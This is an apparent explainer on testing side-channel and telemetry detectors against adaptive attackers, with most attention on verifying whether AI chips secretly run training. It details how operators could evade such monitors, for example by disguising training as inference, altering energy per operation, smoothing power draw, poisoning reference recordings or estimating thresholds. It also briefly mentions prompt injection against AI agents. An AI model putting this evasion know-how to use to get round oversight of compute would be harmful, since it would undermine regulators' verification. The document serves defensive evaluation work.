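# Evaluating side-channel detectors against adaptive attackers

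## Side-channel detectors and how their errors are counted

A side channel is a by-product of computation, such as power draw, electromagnetic emission, timing or the values of a processor's internal counters, that reveals something about the work a machine is doing. A side-channel detector scores recordings of these by-products and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can give an outsider evidence about what a machine is running without access to the machine's programs or data. A detector can miss forbidden work, or raise an alarm when there is none. Anyone relying on a detector has to know how often each error happens, and how the rate of misses changes when the person running the forbidden work tries to hide it.

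Side channels first became known as a weakness because attackers could work out a chip's secret encryption keys by measuring its power draw. Defenders can use the same measurements, and published detectors do so in four main ways. One is finding malware on embedded systems, the small single-purpose computers inside vehicles, weapons and industrial equipment. These often lack the memory for antivirus software, and *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that malware searching a device for security software cannot find a probe outside it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) screens microcontrollers for tampered firmware (a device's built-in software) before they go into products. Other detectors look for cache attacks, in which one program spies on another through memory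 hardware that the two share. The newest use is checking what AI chips run. Proposed international agreements would restrict the training of large AI models, and a verifier would have to check the chips without relying on the word of the operator, the party that runs them.

"Side-channel detection" can also mean detecting attacks that exploit a side channel, such as cache attacks. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) explains that programs share this memory, so a spying program can time its own memory accesses and infer from their speed what another program has accessed. The detector tries to notice the attack, usually by reading performance counters. A detector of hidden AI training, by contrast, reads a side channel to find something other than a side-channel attack. Both kinds of detector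 turn a hardware trace into a score and an alarm, and their errors are counted in the same way.

### Why computation leaves traces

Bae and colleagues explain that the circuits in a processor core draw current from the chip's power rail as they switch at each clock tick, and that this current gives off an electromagnetic signal at the clock frequency. Different instructions use different circuits, so the current and the strength of the emission change with the program. Repetition is especially visible because a loop with period *T*, on a chip with clock frequency *f*, adds peaks at *f* ± *n*/*T*, where *n* is any positive whole number. On a 600 MHz chip, a loop of 17 clock cycles puts those peaks about 35 MHz apart. If the loop's length varies slightly, the peaks spread into bumps, and irregular work leaves only a broad hump around the clock frequency.

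Performance counters are a more direct record. The Linux perf wiki describes them as hardware registers that count events such as executed instructions, cache misses (lookups that do not find their data in the cache) and wrongly predicted branches. Manufacturers built them for debugging, but attacks also change the counts. In *Characterizing the Variance Envelope*, Kotha (2026) ran an attack that repeatedly flushes shared data from the cache and times how long it takes to reload. The share of last-level cache lookups that missed rose to nearly 1.0 on all three processors compared. The median for ordinary programs on the Intel processor was 0.69.

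The AI examples depend on the difference between training and inference. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), works backwards to find how each of the model's numerical parameters contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters (the optimizer update). Training repeats this step many thousands of times, and for a large model it spreads the work over many chips that must exchange results at every step. Inference is the use of a trained model, which needs only the forward pass and leaves the parameters unchanged. A language model answers a request in two stages. Prefill processes the whole prompt, and decode then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

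The extra phases of training show in the power draw. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so it uses more energy. The optimizer update probably spends most of its time moving data in memory, so it draws less power than the other phases. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the most distinctive sign of training in a single chip's current. During a large training run, the power draw of a whole data centre also rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this cycle as it drifts, and tested it on simulated power data.

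### Off-chip sensors and on-chip telemetry

An off-chip sensor sits outside the monitored machine and works without the machine's software. It may be a coil around a supply cable, a tiny probe held over a processor, or a power meter on the line that feeds a building. On-chip telemetry is data the chip produces about its own operation, including performance counters. Rahman and Tajdari took nine such readings once a second from NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), including utilisation, memory use, power, temperature and clock speed.

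Telemetry takes almost no resources to collect and covers several quantities at once. But software under the operator's control reads it out before it reaches the verifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator could make up values or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume special hardware that prevents both, so their results hold only where that hardware exists.

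An off-chip probe measures fewer quantities but is faster and more independent. Gargiulo and Kulp measured only current, ten million times a second. Someone must also gain access to the machine, install the probe and guard it. A sensor further away is easier to install, but its readings are harder to interpret. At a data centre's meter, the power used by one job is mixed with everything else on the line, and a slow meter can lose the signal altogether. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, averaging each meter reading over one second weakened the training rhythm about a hundredfold relative to the meter's own noise.

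### From recording to alarm

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives a full example, from sensor to alarm. The operator declares what work a GPU does, and the detector has to detect any other work.

1. **Sensor.** A current probe on one of the GPU's supply cables feeds a digitiser that takes about 200,000 readings a second.
2. **Window.** The software cuts the recording into stretches of 5 seconds, each about a million readings long. Each window will get one score.
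3. **Features.** For every window it computes 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal, such as how its energy spreads over frequencies and how its strength rises and falls. None of them depends on the absolute size of the current.
4. **Score.** A statistical model turns the 25 numbers into one. A high score means that the window is unlike the declared work.
5. **Threshold.** The detector flags a window that scores above 0.629, a value that Kimpson derived from separate recordings of declared work.
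6. **Alarm.** An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows carry a flag, and ends after five in a row without one.

Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows of undeclared work, including training, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlap only because the first window after decode starts is atypical. In continuous use, a new window starts every second, overlapping the previous one, so an alarm can come quickly. When hidden training triggered a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. Under the three-of-five rule, a single flagged window does not trigger an alarm, so counts of flagged windows and counts of alarms are different statistics, even for the same recording.

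Detectors of cache attacks use the same stages with different inputs. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes a workflow in which a trained model uses features such as cache miss rates to distinguish attacks from normal behaviour, and the system can respond to an alert by logging the incident or killing the suspect process.

### Classifiers and signature checks

The score in step 4 can come from two different kinds of model. A classifier trains on examples labelled permitted or forbidden, and its score measures how much a window resembles the forbidden ones. Gargiulo and Kulp used random forests, large collections of decision trees that vote. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference.

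A signature check uses only recordings of permitted work, called its reference, and flags whatever departs from them. Kimpson's detector in the example above is a signature check whose reference covers decode, prefill and an idle chip. Bae and colleagues built theirs on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording and then reconstructs it. It is trained only on normal work, so it reconstructs unfamiliar signals badly, and the size of the reconstruction error is the score.

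The case for the signature check is that nobody can collect examples of every forbidden activity. *AdvScan* (2026) notes that malware recordings are hard to obtain in the necessary volume and to keep current, and a tamperer or hidden trainer may do something that no training set contains. However, a signature check's alarm is less specific than a classifier's. It means only that the activity is not what the operator declared, whereas a classifier's alarm means that the activity looks like training. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and a classifier on the same recordings never raised an alarm. Both were correct, because the work was undeclared but was not training. The signature check also flagged every window of a run that carried out training steps but discarded each update, so an alarm does not prove that anyone trained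 a model.

Some of these terms have the opposite meaning in the cache-attack literature. In Kosasih's survey, a "signature-based" detector matches readings against known attacks, and an "anomaly-based" detector compares them with normal behaviour. Kimpson's signature check would be anomaly-based by these definitions.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester gives a detector 2,100 windows, knowing what the machine was doing in each, and counts the flagged windows at three threshold settings. These counts are invented for illustration.

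| Work in the window | Windows | Flagged, high threshold | Flagged, middle threshold | Flagged, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 150 |
| Forbidden, undisguised | 1,000 | 900 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Forbidden, disguised | 100 | 15 | 40 | 75 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows that the detector flags, which at the middle threshold is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of forbidden windows that it flags, which is 98% for undisguised work and 40% for disguised work. The evasion rate is the share of disguised forbidden windows that it misses, here 60%. All three rates can also be calculated over whole runs instead of windows (a run is one continuous execution of a workload), and some authors give false alarms per hour.

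Papers use several names for the same quantities. Rahman and Tajdari call the detection rate "recall" (98.90%) and the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate" (3.06%). They also report specificity (96.94%), which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, and precision (97.39%), which is the share of flags that were correct. Precision changes with the proportion of forbidden work in the test, even if the detector stays the same.

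Abstracts most often report accuracy, the share of all windows that the detector gets right. At the middle threshold, accuracy on ordinary data, the first two rows of the table, is (980 + 980) / 2,000, or 98%. It would still be 98% if the detector caught none or all of the 100 disguised windows in the third row, instead of 40, because the calculation leaves them out. Pooling all three rows helps little. It gives 2,000 correct out of 2,100, about 95%, for a detector that misses most disguised work. With 1,000 disguised windows and the same 40% detection rate, pooled accuracy would drop to about 79%, so it mostly reflects how many disguised windows the tester chose to include.

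Real detectors show the same gap. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector was 97% accurate on ordinary recordings from AI models kept out of its training data, but a reader could not have predicted from that figure which disguise would work. When they trained the detector only on ordinary recordings and tested it on four disguises, it caught every recording of one disguise. For another, the 95% interval for its detection rate was 30 to 74% across seventeen AI models, until they added a rule aimed at that disguise.

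Error rates at a single threshold also describe a detector incompletely, because a different threshold could catch more forbidden work at the expense of more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. For undisguised work, the table gives three points on this curve: 90% detection at 0.2% false alarms, 98% at 2%, and 100% at 15%. Disguised work has a much lower curve, with detection rates of 15%, 40% and 75% at the same three false-alarm rates. Papers that print only one ROC curve usually print the one for undisguised work.

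Many authors reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden window scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector with a high AUC can still have a low detection rate at the threshold used in practice. For one of the firmware changes that Thummala and colleagues tested, a single flipped bit in the encrypted output, the detector had an AUC of 0.944 but caught only 52.6% of the recordings at a 1% false-alarm rate.

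Their test of a hidden backdoor command had an odder result. The detector flagged none of the 1,000 backdoor recordings. They say that the backdoor code never ran while they recorded, and that this left the detector at chance level. But they report an AUC of 0.000, and chance is 0.5. An AUC of zero means that practically every backdoor recording scored lower, and so looked more normal, than the clean ones. If the two sets of recordings had been indistinguishable, about 10 of the 1,000 should have crossed the 1% threshold by accident, so some other difference between the sets probably moved the scores.

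## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and controls

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, powers and limits, and therefore which attackers an error rate applies to. Without one, a 40% detection rate on disguised work is hard to interpret, because the disguise could have been designed by a student who had never seen the detector or by an engineer who had spent months studying a copy of it.

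The usual way to describe a threat model comes from research on machine-learning classifiers. From 2013 onwards, researchers showed that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and they called such inputs adversarial examples. Many groups proposed defences, most of which failed soon after publication. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) put much of the blame on poor testing and asked everyone proposing a defence to begin by stating the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is mainly about inputs such as images and came out seven years before the detectors of hidden AI training, but the same three headings work for side channels.

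Their main argument for a threat model is that an experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim. "This detector resists evasion" is trivially false if the attacker may cut the sensor's cable, and impossible to refute if the author can declare each successful attack unfair afterwards. A single experiment could refute the narrower claim that "this detector resists an operator who controls all the software but cannot touch the probe". Likewise, an attack that uses powers outside the stated threat model may show that the detector is of little practical use, but it does not disprove the author's claim.

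### What counts as success for the attacker

Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, since an attacker gains nothing of interest by getting a harmless program flagged. The papers on AI chips give the operator different things to hide, so the mistake that matters differs between them. Gargiulo and Kulp consider an operator who wants training to pass as inference. Kimpson also looks for training, but with a signature check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much computation ran, whatever its kind. An operator who declares some inference and then runs twice as much has broken a limit on total computation, but a training classifier would not catch this, and perhaps a signature check would not either.

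An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. An operator might gain a good deal by running a harmless program that repeatedly sets off the detector, until inspectors stop taking its alarms seriously. In their study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues leave out decoys that imitate the power pattern of training, because an operator gains nothing by manufacturing evidence of the activity it wants to hide. That reasoning is right for an operator whose only aim is to avoid an alarm. A threat model for long-term monitoring should probably also include the goal of discrediting alarms, even though a count of missed detections would not measure it.

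### Why "small changes" is the wrong limit

Every threat model has to restrict the attacker somehow, because an attacker with unlimited powers could simply rewrite the detector. Research on adversarial examples usually restricts the size of the change. Let *x* be an ordinary input with the correct label *y*, *f* the classifier, and *L* a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker may replace *x* with any *x*′ whose distance from it, *D*(*x*, *x*′), is below a limit *ε*. Carlini and colleagues give the worst-case loss as

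E₍*x*,*y*₎ [ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ], with the maximum taken over all *x*′ such that *D*(*x*, *x*′) < *ε*.

For each input, the attacker picks the permitted change that does the most damage, and E averages the result over the inputs. For an image, *D* might be the largest change to any single pixel. The limit is meant to keep the correct label the same, since a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat.

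Two assumptions behind this formula fail for side channels. One is that the attacker can edit the input directly, pixel by pixel. An operator controls a current probe's readings only indirectly, by choosing what the machine does, and the chip's physics determines the resulting current. Many small changes to a recording are therefore impossible, because no program would produce them.

The other is that the change must be small. Carlini and colleagues themselves make an exception for malware, where the altered program may look completely different as long as it still does its harm and escapes detection. Likewise, an operator hiding a training run may change the power trace beyond recognition, provided that the model still gets trained. The operator is limited by the loss of performance, since changes to the run's schedule reduce its speed, its progress per unit of computation, or both, as Kimpson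 and colleagues point out.

A version of the formula for side channels would replace the limit on distance with a limit on cost:

worst-case evasion rate = max Pr[ *s*(*G*(*w*) + *η*) ≤ *τ* ], with the maximum taken over all *w* in *W*(*c*).

Here *W*(*c*) is the set of all ways to complete the forbidden task at a cost of at most *c*. *G* is the physics that turns a workload *w* into a recording, *η* is the sensor's noise, *s* is the detector's score, and *τ* is the threshold. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly, because nobody can list everything in *W*(*c*). Carlini and colleagues describe the same difficulty for images. A few hundred random samples give a good estimate of average performance, but they do not reveal the worst case. A tester who tries five disguises learns the highest evasion rate among those five, and the true maximum may be higher.

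How much freedom the physics leaves is a matter of dispute. Rahman and Tajdari regard energy as a constraint that no evader can escape. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times the energy of inference on them, so in their view an evader can only move the energy use around or train less. The covert-compute paper by Kimpson and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. They write the power draw as

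*P*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) *F*(*t*) + *P*₀(*t*),

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy per operation, and *P*₀ the overhead for idle circuits, cooling and so on. The meter shows only *P*. A large amount of cheap computation can produce the same trace as a small amount of expensive computation, and the operator has considerable control over *r*. It depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the supply voltage and where in memory the data sits. Published estimates for one older generation of chips run from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation. The threefold ratio therefore holds only if the hidden training and the declared inference pay about the same for each operation.

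The covert-compute paper also shows how strongly a result can depend on what each side is assumed to be able to do. On NVIDIA A100 chips, a verifier with a perfect power meter and little else could not rule out hidden computation of up to 1.16 times the machine's maximum in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.) This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but an actual disguise still hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. Under the most restrictive assumptions, where the verifier could re-run the declared work under observed operating conditions, the bound fell about twentyfold, to 0.059, with no improvement in the meter.

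### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the detector, including its fitted parameters. A black-box attacker does not, although some can submit inputs and see the verdicts. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

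Two main arguments support the assumption. First, designs leak, so a defence that works only while its design is secret could fail at any time, perhaps without the defender noticing. Second, a detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, but a test against an ignorant attacker gives no assurance about an informed one.

The designs of the detectors of hidden training are already public. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings and fitted models, and Kimpson has published both code and data. A regulator could keep its own version private, but it would have to do so for years while operators had strong reasons to obtain it. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a regulator should treat Rahman and Tajdari's white-box test as the ordinary case and plan around its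 results, which are the lowest in their study. Rahman and Tajdari instead call the test a "disaster scenario" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

The principle does leave room for some secrets. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a legitimate secret in a defence:

1. The defender can easily replace it if it leaks.
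2. An attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it.

The verifier can change the detection threshold in seconds, but keeping the new value secret would hide little from an operator who knew the old one. False alarms limit how low the threshold can go, and in Kimpson's recordings it could rise by only about 0.03 before the detector began to miss undeclared work. Any replacement would therefore have to be close to the old value.

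The second condition is harder to meet. If inspectors respond to an alarm, the operator learns which side of the threshold a piece of work fell on, and each response narrows the range where the threshold could lie. The operator might not need these responses. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of a set of declared recordings exceeded, so an operator who knew this rule could run the same declared work, record it with a similar probe and estimate the threshold. A threshold therefore fails the second condition and only partly meets the first, and a tester should assume that the attacker knows its value.

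Meter noise is a much better secret. In the data-centre study, Kimpson and colleagues let the operator know the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the meter's specification, and withhold only the actual noise in the readings. The meter produces fresh noise with each reading, so there is nothing to replace. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, past values also don't help predict future ones. Carlini and colleagues likewise consider fresh randomness a legitimate secret, as long as the attacker is allowed to know its distribution.

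The noise term in the data-centre study covers both the meter's own noise and electrical interference from the operator's side of the meter, such as the slow oscillation of a chip's power controller. The operator may be able to observe or influence that interference, so only the meter's own noise can properly be treated as secret. Keeping it secret is legitimate but gives the verifier almost no protection, because the noise is so small. In the study's simulations, it was about 0.5% of the average reading. Within the frequencies that the detector searches, the fluctuations of ordinary inference carried about ten thousand times as much power as the meter noise.

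A verifier can strengthen its secret by deliberately adding randomness. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) describes a malware detector that switches at random between several base detectors, using a strategy derived from game theory. The optimised switching caught more than 45% of the malware, and more than 30% of the evasive malware, that the earlier version had missed. Its designers assumed that the attacker did not know the precise implementation. That assumption was unnecessary, because a fresh random choice meets both conditions by itself. They could have given the attacker the base detectors and the switching probabilities and withheld only the draws. Because they withheld more than that, we can't tell how much of the protection comes from the randomness and how much from the attacker's ignorance of the implementation.

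### Who controls the sensor, the path and the reference

Carlini and colleagues exclude attacks on the data-processing pipeline from their scope. A side-channel detector's pipeline begins with a sensor in a building that the attacker may own, so anyone writing a threat model for the detector has to specify who controls each part of the pipeline.

In the off-chip studies, the verifier owns the sensor, but ownership does not fully secure it because it stays on the operator's premises. Kimpson and colleagues therefore specify a tamper-evident meter, one that shows signs of any interference. Gargiulo and Kulp say that a probe would need its own regulation, mechanisms to protect its readings, and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the authority. None of these studies tested whether a determined operator could defeat such protections. Their detection rates depend on the assumption that the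 readings are genuine.

For on-chip telemetry, the answer depends on who the attacker is. Rahman and Tajdari consider two. One is a cloud tenant, who rents chips and wants to hide training from the cloud company. The tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system of the host machine or the hardware, so the company can read the telemetry without passing through anything the tenant controls. The other is a hardware operator, who owns the chips and wants to hide training from an outside regulator. This attacker controls all the software, so the special hardware that Rahman and Tajdari assume has to provide three protections:

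- a way to read the counters that the operator cannot alter;
- a signature on each transmission, so that nobody can substitute or replay old readings;
- a check at start-up that the monitoring software is the genuine version.

According to the covert-compute paper by Kimpson and colleagues, tamper-resistant read paths and verified monitoring firmware do not yet exist. The telemetry results therefore apply to a cloud company watching its tenants, but not yet to a regulator watching a company that owns its chips.

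Genuine readings can still mislead if the declaration is false. The covert-compute paper lists "trusted declaration", the assumption that the declared work really ran, separately from "trusted meter". A power meter cannot confirm that the work ran, because an operator who skipped part of it could use the energy for something else while the total stayed plausible. Checking the declaration would require other methods, such as re-running samples of the declared work and comparing the results.

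In the data-centre study, the path between machine and meter belongs to the operator and includes power supplies, distribution equipment and any energy storage. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a path that removed 90% or more of the power swing at certain frequencies cut the detection rate for undisguised training from nearly 100% to between 45% and 63%. A large enough energy store could flatten the load entirely and erase any passive signature. They do not model that case, but as a remedy they propose putting another meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself. Data centres may install smoothing equipment anyway to protect the grid, so its presence is not evidence of cheating.

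A probe next to the chip has a much shorter path but may not measure all of the chip's current. Kimpson's probe measured one supply cable and missed the current the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board.

A signature check is only as trustworthy as its reference recordings. In Kimpson's scheme, the verifier records permitted work on the operator's own chips. An operator who secretly trains during that session can cause the detector to accept training as permitted work, and the detector may then show no sign of failure. Kimpson compares this to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors match each item against a template and the hard part is showing that the template is authentic. The verifier could avoid the problem by making the recordings on its own hardware, but they would then have to remain valid on different chips. The verifier has the same choice when collecting labelled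 examples for a classifier.

### Four threat models side by side

The table sets out what the four detection studies from 2026 assume. All of them are about finding hidden AI training.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Cloud tenant or owner of the chips | Operator of one GPU | Operator of one GPU | Operator of a data centre |
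| Goal | Pass training off as inference or non-AI work | Pass training off as inference | Hide training within or beside declared work | Train without an alarm |
| Knowledge of the detector | Full access to its internals in the last of five rounds | Not specified in the main text | Not used to tune the disguises | Everything except the meter noise |
| Attacker controls | Own programs (tenant) or all software (owner) | The GPU and the training program | All software on the GPU, and possibly the work recorded for the reference | All jobs, their schedule and the power-delivery path |
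| Sensor | On-chip telemetry, protected by hardware in the owner's case | Verifier's current probe | Verifier's current probe | Verifier's tamper-evident power meter |
| Left out | Altered, disabled or invented telemetry | Finer-grained changes to how the work runs | Disguises tuned to the detector; interference with the probe | Meter tampering; decoys; training without a shared rhythm or with one outside the searched range; storage that flattens the load |

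The last row lists what the researchers left out, which matters most to operators and anyone else who wants to use the results. Some omissions are less serious than others. Meter tampering is a problem for engineers and inspectors, and excluding it lets the researchers study one thing at a time. Kimpson openly excludes attackers who tune their disguises, but under Kerckhoffs' principle, a tester should expect them. The detection rate of at least 99.9% does not cover such attackers.

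No column is strictly tougher than the others. Kimpson and colleagues give the operator the most knowledge but restrict the kind of training the operator may run. Kimpson gives the operator less knowledge but lets the operator corrupt the reference. Ranking the four detectors by their headline detection rates would therefore reflect differences between the attackers as much as differences between the detectors.

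### How often cache-attack studies consider evasion

Kosasih surveyed 48 papers that propose detecting cache attacks with performance counters. One of the survey's four criteria was whether each paper's authors had considered an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

| Treatment of evasive attacks | Papers | Share of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the detector on some modified attack | 8 | 17% |
| Acknowledged the possibility but did not test it | 14 | 29% |
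| Did not mention it | 26 | 54% |

Of the 48 papers, 39 measured accuracy and 22 acknowledged that an attacker might evade the detector. Eight of those 22 did an experiment, counting any attempt to modify an attack, even if the modification wasn't designed against the paper's own detector. In most of this literature, a high accuracy figure describes performance against published demonstration code that nobody had tried to hide.

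The survey covers papers up to 2023, so its figures exclude newer detectors. Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, again listed a weak threat model among four main shortcomings of the field. They found that existing proposals assume an attacker who uses some variant of a published attack and makes no effort to conceal it.

Other researchers can seldom run the missing tests because they rarely have a working copy of the detector. Kosasih found code online for two of the 48 papers and requested it for the other 46. Thirteen teams sent code, and only two detectors worked.

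## What makes a test attacker adaptive

An adaptive attacker designs the attack against the particular detector under test. The tester must therefore settle everything about the detector, including its training data, features and threshold, before the attacker starts work. If the defender then improves the detector, the improved version needs a new test, because no attacker has yet designed an attack against it.

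An adaptive attacker acts after the detector is built and designs the attack to evade it. Kimpson ran two random forests already published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings, some of which contained training hidden beside declared inference on the same GPU. The forest trained only on undisguised work missed every window of one such run. Kimpson had not designed the run to beat that forest, so the result shows a gap in detection but not how far an attacker could exploit it after studying the forest.

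Attackers can also be more or less adaptive. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for AI systems that look up documents before answering, says that researchers use "adaptive attacker" too loosely, and describes its own attacker as adaptive but minimal. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines the term more exactly, as an attacker that may query the defended system for up to ten rounds and starts afresh for each defence. It distinguishes this from a non-adaptive attacker, which uses one fixed attack without knowing the defence, and a transfer attacker, which reuses attacks optimised against a different system. A side-channel test could likewise state how many attempts, how much time and what level of access its attacker has.

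Papers on side-channel detectors report several other tests that can look adaptive.

| Test | What is new to the detector | Who moves last | What the detection rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen runs or models | Fresh recordings, or AI models absent from its training data | No attacker takes part | Whether it learned the activity or only particular recordings |
| Seen disguises | Fresh recordings of disguises in its training data | Defender | Whether it can learn those disguises |
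| Fixed list of disguises | Disguises chosen without regard to this detector | Neither side responds to the other | Performance against the list |
| Held-out strategy | One kind of disguise, after training on the other kinds | Defender | Transfer from familiar disguises to an unfamiliar one |
| Adaptive attack | A disguise designed against the finished detector | Attacker | Resistance to an attacker with the stated knowledge and effort |

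Kimpson tested two detectors on unfamiliar disguises, but neither test was adaptive. The first detector was a signature check. Every disguise is unfamiliar to a signature check, so its detection rate of at least 99.9% over five kinds of disguise is a good result on unfamiliar strategies. For comparison, Kimpson also trained a classifier five times, leaving out a different kind of disguise each time. The classifier caught every window of four of the omitted kinds, and 76% of the windows in the worst run of the fifth.

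The data-centre study is harder to classify. Its operator knows the detector, and several of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried disturb the rhythm that the detector follows. But they tested each disguise over a preset range of strengths, for a total of 46 settings, instead of searching for whatever best evaded the detector. The detector caught at least 95% of the simulated traces at 43 of those settings. The most effective setting hid 55% of five-minute windows. They then tried a second form of the same kind of disguise, which hid 73%. Stopping at the original list would have understated the evasion rate by 18 percentage points, and a third form might hide more.

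### Why failed non-adaptive attacks are weak evidence

Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility". Their reasoning, applied to side-channel detectors, runs as follows:

1. A claim of resistance covers every attack that the threat model allows, so a single successful attack refutes it.
2. A real attacker chooses a disguise after the detector exists and, under Kerckhoffs' principle, knows how it works.
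3. People designed the disguises on an existing list against earlier detectors, or against none.
4. Those disguises may fail against a new detector for reasons unrelated to its strength. It may simply read a different part of the signal from the part they hide.
5. A weak detector will therefore often pass the same test, and a pass does little to separate weak detectors from strong ones.

Passing a test against old disguises can be weak evidence that a detector is strong. Suppose a tester thinks a new detector is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong detector has a 95% chance of stopping every disguise on an old list, and a weak one has an 80% chance. A pass then raises the probability that the detector is strong from 50% to only 54%. Suppose instead that the tester uses an adaptive attack, which a strong detector still has a 95% chance of stopping but a weak one has only a 20% chance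 of stopping. A pass then raises the probability from 50% to 83%.

More tests of the same sort don't help much if dangerous cases are rare. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searching for one directly might find it quickly.

The argument depends most on the fifth step, and there is evidence for it. Kosasih's cache-attack detector caught published demonstration attacks with perfect accuracy but missed attacks modified to avoid detection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI agents, which attackers can mislead by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. Defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks let adaptive ones succeed up to 50% of the time. That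 comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. Someone who tampers with firmware in a factory may not know that a particular buyer screens its chips by power draw, or how the screening works. A list of ordinary tampering methods may represent that attacker fairly well. Carlini and colleagues would call testing against such a list a bare minimum, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Their position is stronger for hidden AI training, where the operator would know about the monitoring agreement and would have the resources to study the detector.

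A detector that fails a non-adaptive test is also vulnerable to adaptive attackers. If a disguise evades the detector without being tailored to it, an attacker can use that disguise unchanged.

### The reply that no finite test is enough

Adaptive tests are finite too. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that watching a system fail can show it is insecure, but no observation can show it is secure, because the failure may not have happened yet. If an attacker gives up after a month, a second month might still have succeeded. *TriShieldRAG* applies the point to repaired detectors, which might withstand the attacker who exposed the original's weakness but fail against the next attacker.

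The reply is correct, and it rules out any claim that a test has proved a detector secure. But adaptive tests are still more informative. In the invented example, an adaptive test left a 17% chance that the detector was weak, while the old list left 46%. A tester can also make a narrower claim that the evidence supports, such as "four engineers with a full copy of the detector worked for two months and found no disguise with a detection rate below 90%". Herley notes that predictions of failure become falsifiable once they have a time limit. Limits on the attacker's time and access make the tester's claim falsifiable in the same way.

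Herley's argument also creates a difficulty for people who keep asking for tougher tests. Refuting the claim that a precaution is necessary for security would take a system known to be secure without it. Nobody can ever produce one, so precautions accumulate and none is ever dropped. The claim that a detector is unsafe until it has survived an adaptive attack can't be refuted for the same reason. The case for adaptive testing needs only the claim that we don't know how well a detector works until it has faced such an attack, which avoids the problem because it is about the evidence.

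Testers have to limit how much effort they put into attacking a detector. A sensible limit is the effort a real attacker would make, which may be far less than the worst imaginable. For example, Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. A government hiding a training run would presumably make more effort than anyone trying to guess that password.

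### Five rounds of attack and repair

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the longest contest of this kind in the literature on hidden training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Their classifier computes 166 features from each window, normally 30 seconds long, and passes them to a random forest of 400 trees.

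In each of five rounds, the researchers designed new disguises aimed at weaknesses of the current classifier, measured how many it caught, and then "hardened" it by adding the new disguises to its training data. After the third and fifth rounds, they also gave it new features. The five rounds produced 20 families of disguise, some with several variants. In the fifth round, the attacker could inspect the internals of the classifier from the fourth round.

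| Round | General kind of disguise | Families | Baseline classifier | Previous round's classifier | Hardened, disguise seen | Hardened, disguise unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered chip utilisation | 3 | 6–96% | (same as baseline) | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, imitation of other work | 6 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
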